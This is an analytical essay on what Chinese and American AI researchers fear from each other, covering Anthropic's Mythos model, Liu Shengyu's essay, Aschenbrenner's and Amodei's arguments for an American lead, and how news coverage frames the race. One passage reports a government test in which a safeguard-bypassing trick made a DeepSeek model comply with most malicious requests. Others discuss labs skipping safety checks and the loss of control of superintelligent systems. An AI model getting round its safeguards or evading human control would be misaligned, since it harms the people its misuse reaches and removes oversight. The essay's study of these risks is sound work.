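After Amodei wrote about DeepSeek and export controls in early 2025, engineers, product managers and investors discussed his essay in WeChat groups. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, written by a member of several of these groups, reports that many of them thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts, and that the essay was small-minded. One engineer listed Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and Amodei as American executives who were calling for restrictions on China's AI industry. These remarks are more useful because the participants were talking to each other rather than to a foreign interviewer, but we have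 only the ones the writer selected.

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. In a blog post, he said he left mainly because Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation" and had cut off Chinese-owned businesses, according to asiabits' *chinese ai star leaves anthropic over china rhetoric*. Yao moved to another American-owned laboratory, so he evidently objected to Anthropic's policy rather than to working for Americans.

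Accusations of theft cause similar resentment. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. An interviewee in *Topology of "China AI"* complains that Americans dismiss real Chinese engineering as stolen and so miss the chance to learn from it. The complaint is more about insult than fear, but such accusations can also be used to argue for new restrictions.

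On the same day in February, the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards so that the military could use its Claude models without restriction. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates Chinese reactions, including some sympathy for the company. One commentator described it as an idealist that would be "crushed under the wheels of power". The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that others argued that American companies call their technology vital to national security in order to seem important, and so strengthen the state's claim to control it. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to fear an American laboratory even if its managers mean China no harm, because the Pentagon might be able to take what the laboratory builds.

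There is less evidence about how Chinese researchers see the limits on chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai found Chinese developers working around a shortage of computing power. This suggests that engineers treat the limits as a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't show whether they think Washington wants to protect itself from the Chinese military or to keep China poor.

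China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, after the Trump administration allowed their sale, is hard to interpret. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the host argues that a country racing to AGI above all else would have bought every chip it could get. That is a fair point against the strongest version of the race narrative, but a government that feared dependence on American suppliers might also refuse the chips, even if it badly wanted computing power. The refusal was also a national decision, and researchers who were short of chips may have disagreed with it.

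Some laboratory leaders sound confident rather than afraid. Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang had reason to sound optimistic because he has a company to promote. Such estimates also matter to the Chinese government. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the government's AI policy has shifted with its view of China's relative strength.

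### Mythos and the fear of having no access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. It shared the model with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. No Chinese company was among them, so the release could raise fears of both attack and exclusion.

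The first Chinese reactions to Mythos were fairly calm. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates several of them, describes the mood in Chinese technology media as "slightly-grudging esteem" and says few people loudly doubted Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI", but Chinese programmers like it and use it even though Anthropic doesn't officially offer it there. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold Mythos back.

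A writer at Founder Park, GeekPark's sister outlet for entrepreneurs, was gloomier. In a satirical article, the writer imagines Amodei selling protection from hackers to companies that share Anthropic's values, and serving them partly in order of how much they pay. The writer argues that Chinese companies had assumed American laboratories would keep selling their best models to everyone. If the laboratories stopped, weaker competitors could no longer distil those models, and would struggle even to find out how they worked. The gap could then widen without any new export control.

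China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that exclusion from Glasswing would make attacks on China more dangerous. They said that Glasswing members could find and fix flaws quickly, while Chinese vendors had to search for the same flaws on their own. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious weaknesses. The analysts said that hackers working for states or for profit would become harder to detect, and that Chinese systems would stay exposed for longer.

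IDC's analysts probably overstated how completely China was shut out. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, Chinese companies can install it too. Mythos, for example, found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library that anyone can download. The delay before a fix appears is still dangerous, and Glasswing does little for software that only Chinese companies maintain. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how a small security firm in Palo Alto, California, used AI tools in September to simulate a major breach of WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has since mitigated the risk, but the demonstration made it easier to imagine a real attack on an app that most Chinese people use every day.

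A cybersecurity researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an worried instead about criminals, who could be Chinese. Wen'an told the Chinese outlet X.PIN that Mythos lowered the barrier to cyberattacks, so that someone with no skill might launch one by talking to an AI. Wen'an therefore supported the restricted release that IDC's analysts saw as a threat, since it let large companies test their defences first.

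By June, commentators with closer links to the government were discussing the model too. One was Li Yan, an office director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) warned that power was becoming concentrated in a few technology giants and that this could intensify geopolitical competition. Li was writing in English for a site about US-China relations and also presented China as a constructive force for humanity, so some of the article is diplomacy.

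### Liu Shengyu's essay

In mid-September 2026, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu published a personal essay on WeChat titled, roughly, "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run fast on a chip, and had built one of the main kernels for DeepSeek's latest model. He expected AI to match him at writing kernels within six months to a year. The essay drew more than 100,000 views and reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, according to *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (Yang, 2026).

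Most of the essay is about Liu losing work he loved. He asks why he keeps improving kernels when better kernels will help replace him sooner, and answers that other companies would carry on if he stopped. He then describes two possible futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority while everyone else gets weak versions.

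Liu thinks Anthropic would bring about the second future. He writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control AGI. He says that would be, "to put it dramatically", as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gives this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models.

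Liu's bomb comparison is part of an argument about access to AI. He fears that a few private companies will control something everyone needs, which would harm poor Americans as well as Chinese people. In the passages that Zhang translates, he doesn't mention the Pentagon or American hackers. The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, had earlier expressed a similar view of American AI when they contrasted DeepSeek's rise with an AI industry dominated by American monopolies. Marianne Lu, a fellow at RAND, analysed their article in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, and the newsletter's editor called some of its comparisons "overly crude".

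People who read only the coverage could get quite different impressions of Liu. Yang's Chinese summary keeps his distrust of Anthropic but leaves out his Hitler comparison, while the Korean journalist Park (2026) puts the comparison in the headline, *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*. Liu added a note on 15 September saying that he had wanted to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand and had not meant to stress how unlikeable Anthropic was. He also said that the views were his own, not his employer's. The note doesn't show whether he meant all of this or was protecting DeepSeek.

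Liu also openly censors himself in the essay, breaking off his description of communism with the remark that it might not get past the censors if he went on. Criticising Anthropic carried no such risk, and it suited both the state media's campaign and his employer, whose business depends on the appeal of open models. The DoNews column *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* notes that Liu's ideals closely match DeepSeek's strategy, and reports that he cannot tell which of the two drives him.

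Zhang takes the response to the essay as a sign of a wider change. Comments on Zhihu, Xiaohongshu and Liu's own blog were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She argues that Chinese technologists grew up believing that their American counterparts shared their hopes for technology, and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. She says the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to conclude that hostility to China is those researchers' only motive.

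This may well be happening, but the comments are weak evidence of how far it has gone. People who comment on a DeepSeek engineer's post probably like DeepSeek already, and those who disagreed had little reason to defend an American company that state television had just attacked. Only four months earlier, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) had found Western writing on AI safety surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. In January, the popular WeChat account AI Era faithfully summarized one of Amodei's essays and called him "gentle and elegant". Opinion may have hardened over the summer, or Zhang and Duff may have been reading different people's writing.

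### Attack, exclusion or accident

Judging by Liu and his readers, Chinese researchers may fear being shut out, or an accident made more likely by an AI race, more than they fear an American attack. The table sorts the clearest statements by what each speaker feared and from whom.

| Speaker | Feared harm | From whom | Object of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Xiaofeng, military academic, 2016 | Falling too far behind to recover before a war | A more advanced military | Attack |
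| Engineers on WeChat, 2025 | Restrictions on China's AI industry | American executives and, through them, Washington | Exclusion |
| Founder Park, April 2026 | The best models going off the market | Anthropic | Exclusion |
| IDC analysts, April 2026 | Exposed infrastructure and no access to the best defences | State-backed and criminal hackers | Exclusion and attack |
| Wen'an, security researcher, April 2026 | Cyberattacks by unskilled people | Criminals | Misuse |
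| Li Yan, think-tank official, June 2026 | Power concentrated in a few companies | Technology giants | Exclusion |
| Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek engineer, September 2026 | A few companies keeping the best AI for themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI | Exclusion |

The part about exclusion holds up fairly well for people who build AI or write about the industry. They mostly fear companies, especially Anthropic, whereas American officials usually talk about the Chinese state. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, shows why Anthropic attracts so much of this fear. The article criticises a policy paper in which the company urged Washington to slow China's AI development. In one of the paper's scenarios, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and writes the rules. Engineers can read Anthropic's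 stated intentions for themselves, though they can still misjudge its motives.

The view is wrong about people who work on security. Hu and Wang Li feared military weakness long before Mythos existed, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS on AI and nuclear weapons describes "persistent deficits in strategic trust" between the two countries. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks in September 2026. Thorbecke reports that Chen ranked threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and "cognitive warfare", and cyber threats second. His concern about social stability is close to the American worry about Chinese propaganda in chatbots, but he was ranking the dangers of AI in general, and some of the deepfakes that worry him could be made in China.

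There is much less evidence that Chinese researchers fear accidents caused by racing. The best of it comes from policy experts. The Cognitive Revolution's host notes that China's national AI safety standards cover loss of control. Xiao argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that both countries could miss the chance to work on safety if they treat AI only as a contest. Most of the elite students surveyed in 2024 doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between the two countries. These people are worried about accidents, but this evidence doesn't show that engineers in the laboratories are.

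Fear of exclusion may make warnings about accidents less believable. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings in September 2026 as "fearmongering" and treated calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The DoNews columnist wrote that a slowdown protects the leader and is suicide for the pursuer. A Chinese engineer who believes this will discount a warning from Anthropic even if it is correct, because Anthropic would benefit from a pause.

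If Tang is right and a Chinese laboratory soon matches Mythos, the fear of exclusion should ease. Chinese companies will be able to search their own software for flaws, which will resolve much of what IDC's analysts complained about. But the American military would still have its own tools. And if the Chinese model were open-weight, the criminals who worry Wen'an could download it too.

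## What American AI researchers and company leaders fear from China

The American AI leaders who write most about China fear the Chinese state, whereas Chinese engineers mostly fear American companies. Amodei has argued the case against the Chinese state at length, as has Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. Both worry less about current Chinese AI than about a future system that could give its first owner power over everyone else.

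### The argument and its premises

Neither man numbers his premises, but together they argue roughly as follows:

1. AI that is much more capable than people may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The Chinese government will try to get it, and could get it first.
4. That government would use it to make repression permanent at home and to dominate other countries.
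5. The United States and its allies would use the same lead more safely.

Therefore the United States must stay ahead, preferably by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner's fear is mostly about war. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series, he imagines billions of automated scientists inventing weapons day and night. He thinks a country without such scientists would be helpless within years.

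Amodei is at least as worried about repression. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Replacing those people with armed drones and surveillance software would remove that check. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those most likely to misuse powerful AI, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He says he has no animus against China and that Chinese people would probably suffer most from such repression.

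The two men propose similar remedies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei called his an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure their supply chains, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that joined them, until even their adversaries were better off giving up the contest. In January 2026 he wrote that withholding chips was perhaps the most important single step.

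Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to keep a lead over China in AI. Its paper *2028* (May 2026), which China's science ministry newspaper attacked, says they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models.

### How soon powerful AI might arrive

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It could work alone for weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that it might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, and Amodei expected this to speed up the development of the next models.

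In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He was no more cautious in November 2026, when he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" in a letter to investors, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) describes his reasoning in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. In his model, 2027 brings two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. He also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

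Aschenbrenner's record gives the forecast some weight. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the 2024 forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but it loosened some export controls and left the laboratories to make commercial deals.

The agreement between Aschenbrenner and Amodei is weaker evidence than it might seem. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was already raising money for a fund based on his thesis when he published it. The fund's largest unlisted holding is now Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner's wife is Amodei's chief of staff (Varun, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2026). METR's estimate is better support because METR doesn't sell AI models, although the estimate relied on Anthropic's internal data.

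Even so, the first premise looks stronger than it did in 2024. But it implies nothing about China, and someone could accept it completely and still fear losing control of an American model more than they fear China.

### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

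He also assumes that superintelligence would squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal rate. At ten times the normal rate, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress and a three-year lead 30, so his comparison works for those leads. But a six-month lead would be worth only five years. To turn six months into a Gulf War advantage, military technology would have to advance at 40 to 60 times the normal rate.

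Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, but only if AI improves itself very rapidly. In that case, he expects the first superintelligent systems to disable opposing armies by hacking them, before anyone has built many new weapons.

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disable a military because software spreads quickly. Drones and missile interceptors need factories, and even Amodei says the physical world may limit how fast powerful AI can work. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new capability for finding software flaws within weeks. Mythos makes this claim easier to believe, though breaking into many systems falls far short of disabling a whole military.

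AI that improves itself doesn't necessarily put the leader more months ahead, though people often assume it must. If two laboratories go through exactly the same stages and one starts six months later, it will always be six months behind, however fast progress becomes. But more will happen in those six months as progress speeds up. If METR's figure held for both laboratories, six months would now contain as much progress as eleven months used to.

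The lead grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower does at the same stage. Anthropic argues that this will happen because the laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and then use better models to build the next ones. If the lead does not grow, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to stop the follower before it catches up.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Aschenbrenner expects AI to find hidden submarines, guide tiny drones to missile sites and greatly improve missile defence. Amodei adds that an attacker might hack the satellites that detect launches. But an attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead. As an illustration, if a country had 300 warheads and an attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none survived.

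A method that disabled the whole command system at once could be much more likely to succeed, so the calculation doesn't prove that deterrence would hold. Amodei says the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, though he doesn't claim it would fail. His argument for caution is reasonable, but it depends on what future AI might be able to do, and no evidence about China could confirm or refute it.

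### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. AI+ covers drug discovery and education as well as factories, hospitals and government offices. "Embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, is a major priority in China's current Five-Year Plan, its fifteenth, and a key target for a new $138 billion national venture fund.

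The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially on semiconductors. Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, so Beijing is making an effort on that scale for chips rather than for AGI. That is only partly reassuring, because a government would build up the same chip industry whether it wanted chips for factories and robots or wanted to keep open the option of building AGI later.

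Chinese companies also spend much less than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

These figures make it hard to believe that China is putting all its resources into a race to AGI, but they are weak evidence about what its laboratories want. American export controls keep them from buying the best chips, and they have less access to capital. A company that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips might spend about the same as one with no interest in it. Chan himself attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to these limits. He also notes that Alibaba, like DeepSeek, talks about pursuing AGI.

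Sheehan describes a Party focused on the next five years, which supports Chan's reading. In Shanghai, Alvin Graylin and his colleagues saw workarounds for scarce computing power. These are harder to interpret, because a developer might need them either to make cheap products or to pursue AGI.

The sceptics are probably right about the government's declared policy, but how much that should reassure Americans is less clear, because the policy can change. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that the Party had not yet recognised the importance of AGI. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was competing hard a year and a half later. He expected the Party to react once AI began to automate programming.

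When Chan testified on 16 April, AI was already automating a good deal of programming, and he still saw no national push for AGI. This counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's prediction. But Anthropic had announced Mythos only nine days earlier, and Beijing became more worried about American AI over the following months, so Chan's description of Chinese policy may already be out of date.

It is harder to tell whether the Chinese military has a secret AGI project, since we wouldn't expect a plan for hospitals and factories to mention one. But a large project would need many chips, and Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The military would probably have to take chips from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies, which could reveal the project.

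Smuggling makes this less certain. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If that many chips can cross the border illegally, a hidden project is possible. But that possibility is not evidence that one exists, and a Chinese analyst could use the same reasoning to assume the worst about the Pentagon.

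### The capability gap in late 2026

Chan estimated in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American ones. A month later, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of how many months the lead is. On 3 December, the commentator Zvi (2026) wrote in passing, while discussing cybersecurity in *AI #197*, as though American companies' closed models had a large lead.

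The best available estimate for late 2026 is therefore that American models lead by at least several months. Tang, the Z.ai cofounder, promised a Chinese model that matches Mythos before the end of the year. If one appears on 31 December, it will arrive just under nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That gap would be useful evidence, though it would be based on only one model and its announcement date.

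Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, because American companies withhold some of their strongest models or restrict access to them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese labs may withhold models too, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary.

Aschenbrenner expected China to try to catch up both by building more and by stealing. He thought it might build larger data centres than the United States, because in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Judging by spending so far, however, the United States appears to be building more. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

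That ratio may not last. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but thinks they may speed up its chip industry later. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had 41 per cent in 2025. The outcome depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, American controls may hold China back at the critical moment, but if it arrives in 2040, they may have helped China build a complete supply chain of its own.

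Theft could close the gap much faster. Aschenbrenner predicted that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and according to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Varun, this has happened. But those spies may not have stolen anything, and stealing an algorithm is less serious than stealing a finished model. A thief who had the trained parameters of the best American model, and enough chips to run it, could catch up almost overnight.

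The American lead in the best models also doesn't extend to every part of AI. Developers download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and security services. A police force, for example, might gain more from an adequate model in every station than from the world's best model in one laboratory.

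### What China's government would do with it

There is good evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for repression. In Xinjiang, its security agencies have combined facial recognition with biometric data and surveillance of communications. Amodei and Anthropic both cite the treatment of the Uyghurs, a concern that doesn't depend on any assumptions about AGI. More capable models would make it easier to read everyone's messages and pick out dissenters.

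An American lead in AI would do little to prevent this, because a government can monitor its own citizens without the best model. Withholding chips might make surveillance more expensive, but reaching AGI first would not necessarily free anyone in Xinjiang. Amodei recognises part of the problem, worrying that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could make its own rule almost impossible to overthrow.

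Anthropic says that the Chinese armed forces buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive hacking. Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Americans have good reason to worry about how China would use AI in a war over Taiwan. But the American military wants it for many of the same purposes, and buying AI doesn't show that either country plans to conquer the world.

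"I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," Aschenbrenner writes, and he acknowledges that the Party might behave responsibly abroad. He bases his fear on its record, including the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan.

The Party's record shows how it treats people it considers its own subjects, including the people of Taiwan. The record is a poor guide to how the Party would treat France or Brazil if nobody could resist it, though it doesn't show that they would be safe. No modern government has had the kind of power Aschenbrenner describes, so he has to guess how any of them would use it.

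Amodei applies some of this suspicion to his own side. He ranks democracies with strong AI second on his list of dangers and AI companies fourth. He points out that a government could run an army of drones with very few people, and that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that would restrain such a government. Four weeks after he published the essay, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove limits on the military's use of its models. Amodei can still plausibly argue that courts and elections make abuse less likely in America than in China, but this is a judgement about how well those institutions would hold up under pressure they have never faced.

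### Whether a larger lead would make AI safer

Amodei and Aschenbrenner also want a lead because they fear accidents. Aschenbrenner argues that if China were two months behind, American laboratories would have no time to check whether they could control their systems. With a two-year lead, they could stop for six months at a critical point and still be ahead.

He doubts that a treaty could achieve the same thing. Nuclear arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' advantage in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

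The plan's weak point is that a lead over China doesn't give an American company a lead over its American competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI could both be two years ahead of DeepSeek but only two months apart. Each would have much the same reason to skip its safety checks as in a close race with China. For the lead to give them time for those checks, the US government would have to make all the American AI companies slow down together, or the companies would have to agree to do so themselves.

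Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. These findings support the fear that criminals will use Chinese models, but they don't show whether a Chinese laboratory would be more likely than an American one to lose control of a far more capable system.

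Anthropic has also moved away from the idea of a single winner. In its 2026 paper, the company says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over who sets the rules. This view is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, but it weakens the case for urgency, because a country that falls behind in 2028 can recover if the contest never ends. Anthropic still argues for urgency on the grounds that an early advantage in computing power compounds, which brings back much of the decisive-advantage argument.

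### Researchers who see it differently

Some researchers disagree with the company leaders. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, has criticised the entente strategy. He sees a growing split in the AI safety field, where one camp believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own company or country should therefore build it first. People outside that camp can have a very low opinion of the Chinese government and still oppose a race to build superintelligence, because a system that nobody can control would be dangerous whichever country built it.

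*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects on different grounds, arguing that Aschenbrenner's story about national security helps create the dangerous world it describes. Aschenbrenner could reply that China would compete anyway, but this is less convincing because he himself thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized the importance of advanced AI.

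Some American researchers work with Chinese colleagues on the risks of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has signed joint statements on AI safety with Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. Contact is also common in ordinary research. Chan says that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers, so they have reason to see those laboratories as sources of ideas as well as competitors.

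American researchers can collaborate with Chinese colleagues and still fear China, and the 2019 survey of researchers and RAND's survey of engineers support different conclusions. Many American researchers may dislike the Chinese government without believing they are in a race to stop it from taking over the world.

### The fears that do not depend on AGI

If AI progress stopped tomorrow, Americans would still have reason to worry about Chinese surveillance, hacking and drones, but the argument that China could win permanently would no longer hold. The table separates the evidence about China from the assumptions about future AI that each fear depends on.

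| Fear | Evidence about China | Assumption about future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher repression inside China | Strong: surveillance in Xinjiang and censorship | None |
| Cyberattacks on the United States | Strong: a history of state hacking, and military interest in AI for it | None, though better models would increase the danger |
| Military use in a war over Taiwan | Fairly strong: threats against Taiwan and military purchases of AI | AI is useful in battle |
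| China reaching AGI first | Mixed: some companies want AGI, but public plans have other priorities | AGI is near, and China can close the gap |
| Lasting Chinese domination of the world | Very weak: inference from repression at home | A lead becomes permanent and nuclear deterrence fails |

The best-supported fears justify better cyberdefence and limits on what Chinese security agencies can buy, but they don't show that a six-month lead is a matter of survival. That conclusion depends on the assumptions about AGI, and someone who doubts them can support many of the same controls on China with much less urgency.

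Amodei can reply that an outcome this bad is worth preventing even if it's unlikely. If four uncertain premises each have a 50 per cent chance of being true when the earlier ones are, there is about a 6 per cent chance that all four are true. A 6 per cent chance of a worldwide dictatorship would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. But an American who fears accidents can use the same reasoning. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk, but if racing China adds 6 percentage points to the chance that somebody loses control of a superintelligent system, racing may be no safer than letting China catch up.

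## News coverage, language and public opinion

Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and neither do most people who write about the other country's AI. They rely on the news, on documents that somebody chose to translate, and on colleagues who have read one or the other. A threat can come to seem larger as information passes through these sources, even if nobody lies.

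### From a Chinese document to an American headline

The process starts when someone decides what to translate. In Washington, national security think tanks do much of this work. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, the centre's leadership describes translation as a core part of its model that has since become more common in Washington. CSET's *The AI race* (2026), a page of press coverage, also lists a recent report of this kind, for which researchers went through thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are better evidence than speeches, though they show what the military wants rather than what it has.

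Even a careful choice of which documents to translate can mislead readers. Suppose Chinese institutions publish 1,000 documents about AI, and 50 of them concern the military. If translators pick 20 of those and 20 of the other 950, and translate them all perfectly, half of what an American can read will still be about the military, compared with 5 per cent of the originals.

Journalists turn plans into stories about a race. In August 2017, a month after China's State Council issued its AI plan, Wired ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race", one of several that CSET's *Mainframes* collects. In November 2018, Bloomberg ran "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race". The plan had set out China's goals for 2030, but someone who read only the Bloomberg headline would have thought China was already ahead.

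Politicians and researchers then repeat the claim. Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, told a debate audience that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now" (Pascal and Hwang, 2019). His evidence was that Beijing had a lot of data and was investing heavily. Data and investment might help China build good AI, but they don't show that it had done so.

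Researchers can spread the idea of an AI race between the US and China while studying it. In 2018, Baobao Zhang, who later led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans responded to messages about China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every participant first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". CSET researchers had warned that the arms-race story "obscures more than it reveals". In February 2026, a CSET expert nonetheless appeared in a South China Morning Post article headed "The AI race", although experts who talk to journalists don't choose the headlines.

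These examples show that each step happens, but not how much fear it adds. Nobody appears to have followed one Chinese document from translation to headline to congressional hearing and recorded what got lost. Sometimes the alarming language was in the original. An American would not be wrong to see a declaration of rivalry in the computer scientist Gao Wen's statement in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

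### Who can read whom

Almost certainly, many Chinese AI researchers read English and few American ones read Chinese, but nobody seems to have measured the difference well. The best indirect evidence is that the leading machine learning conferences are held in English. If as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese, as Chan told Congress, thousands of Chinese researchers read and write technical English. American researchers have no similar professional reason to learn Chinese.

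Chinese engineers have far more American news to choose from than Americans have Chinese news, though many probably read it in translation too, since someone who can read a chip design paper in English may not follow American politics in English. Chinese outlets summarised Amodei's essays within weeks, whereas Americans mostly heard about Liu Shengyu's essay because one newsletter writer translated parts of it.

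Academic comparisons of the two countries' news have the same problem. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used an English-language collection in which the only Chinese sources are the South China Morning Post, which is based in Hong Kong, and China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers. An engineer in Hangzhou is unlikely to get the news from either, so studies of this kind provide little evidence of what mainland readers see.

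Reading English doesn't necessarily make Chinese researchers understand Americans better or fear them less, because it also exposes them to Americans' most hostile statements. Yao Shunyu, for example, didn't need a translator to learn how Anthropic described China. Americans who can't read Chinese miss what Chinese officers write, both those who want to catch up with the Pentagon and those who warn against rushing. Learning the language could make these Americans more or less afraid, depending on what they read.

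### How often American news describes a race

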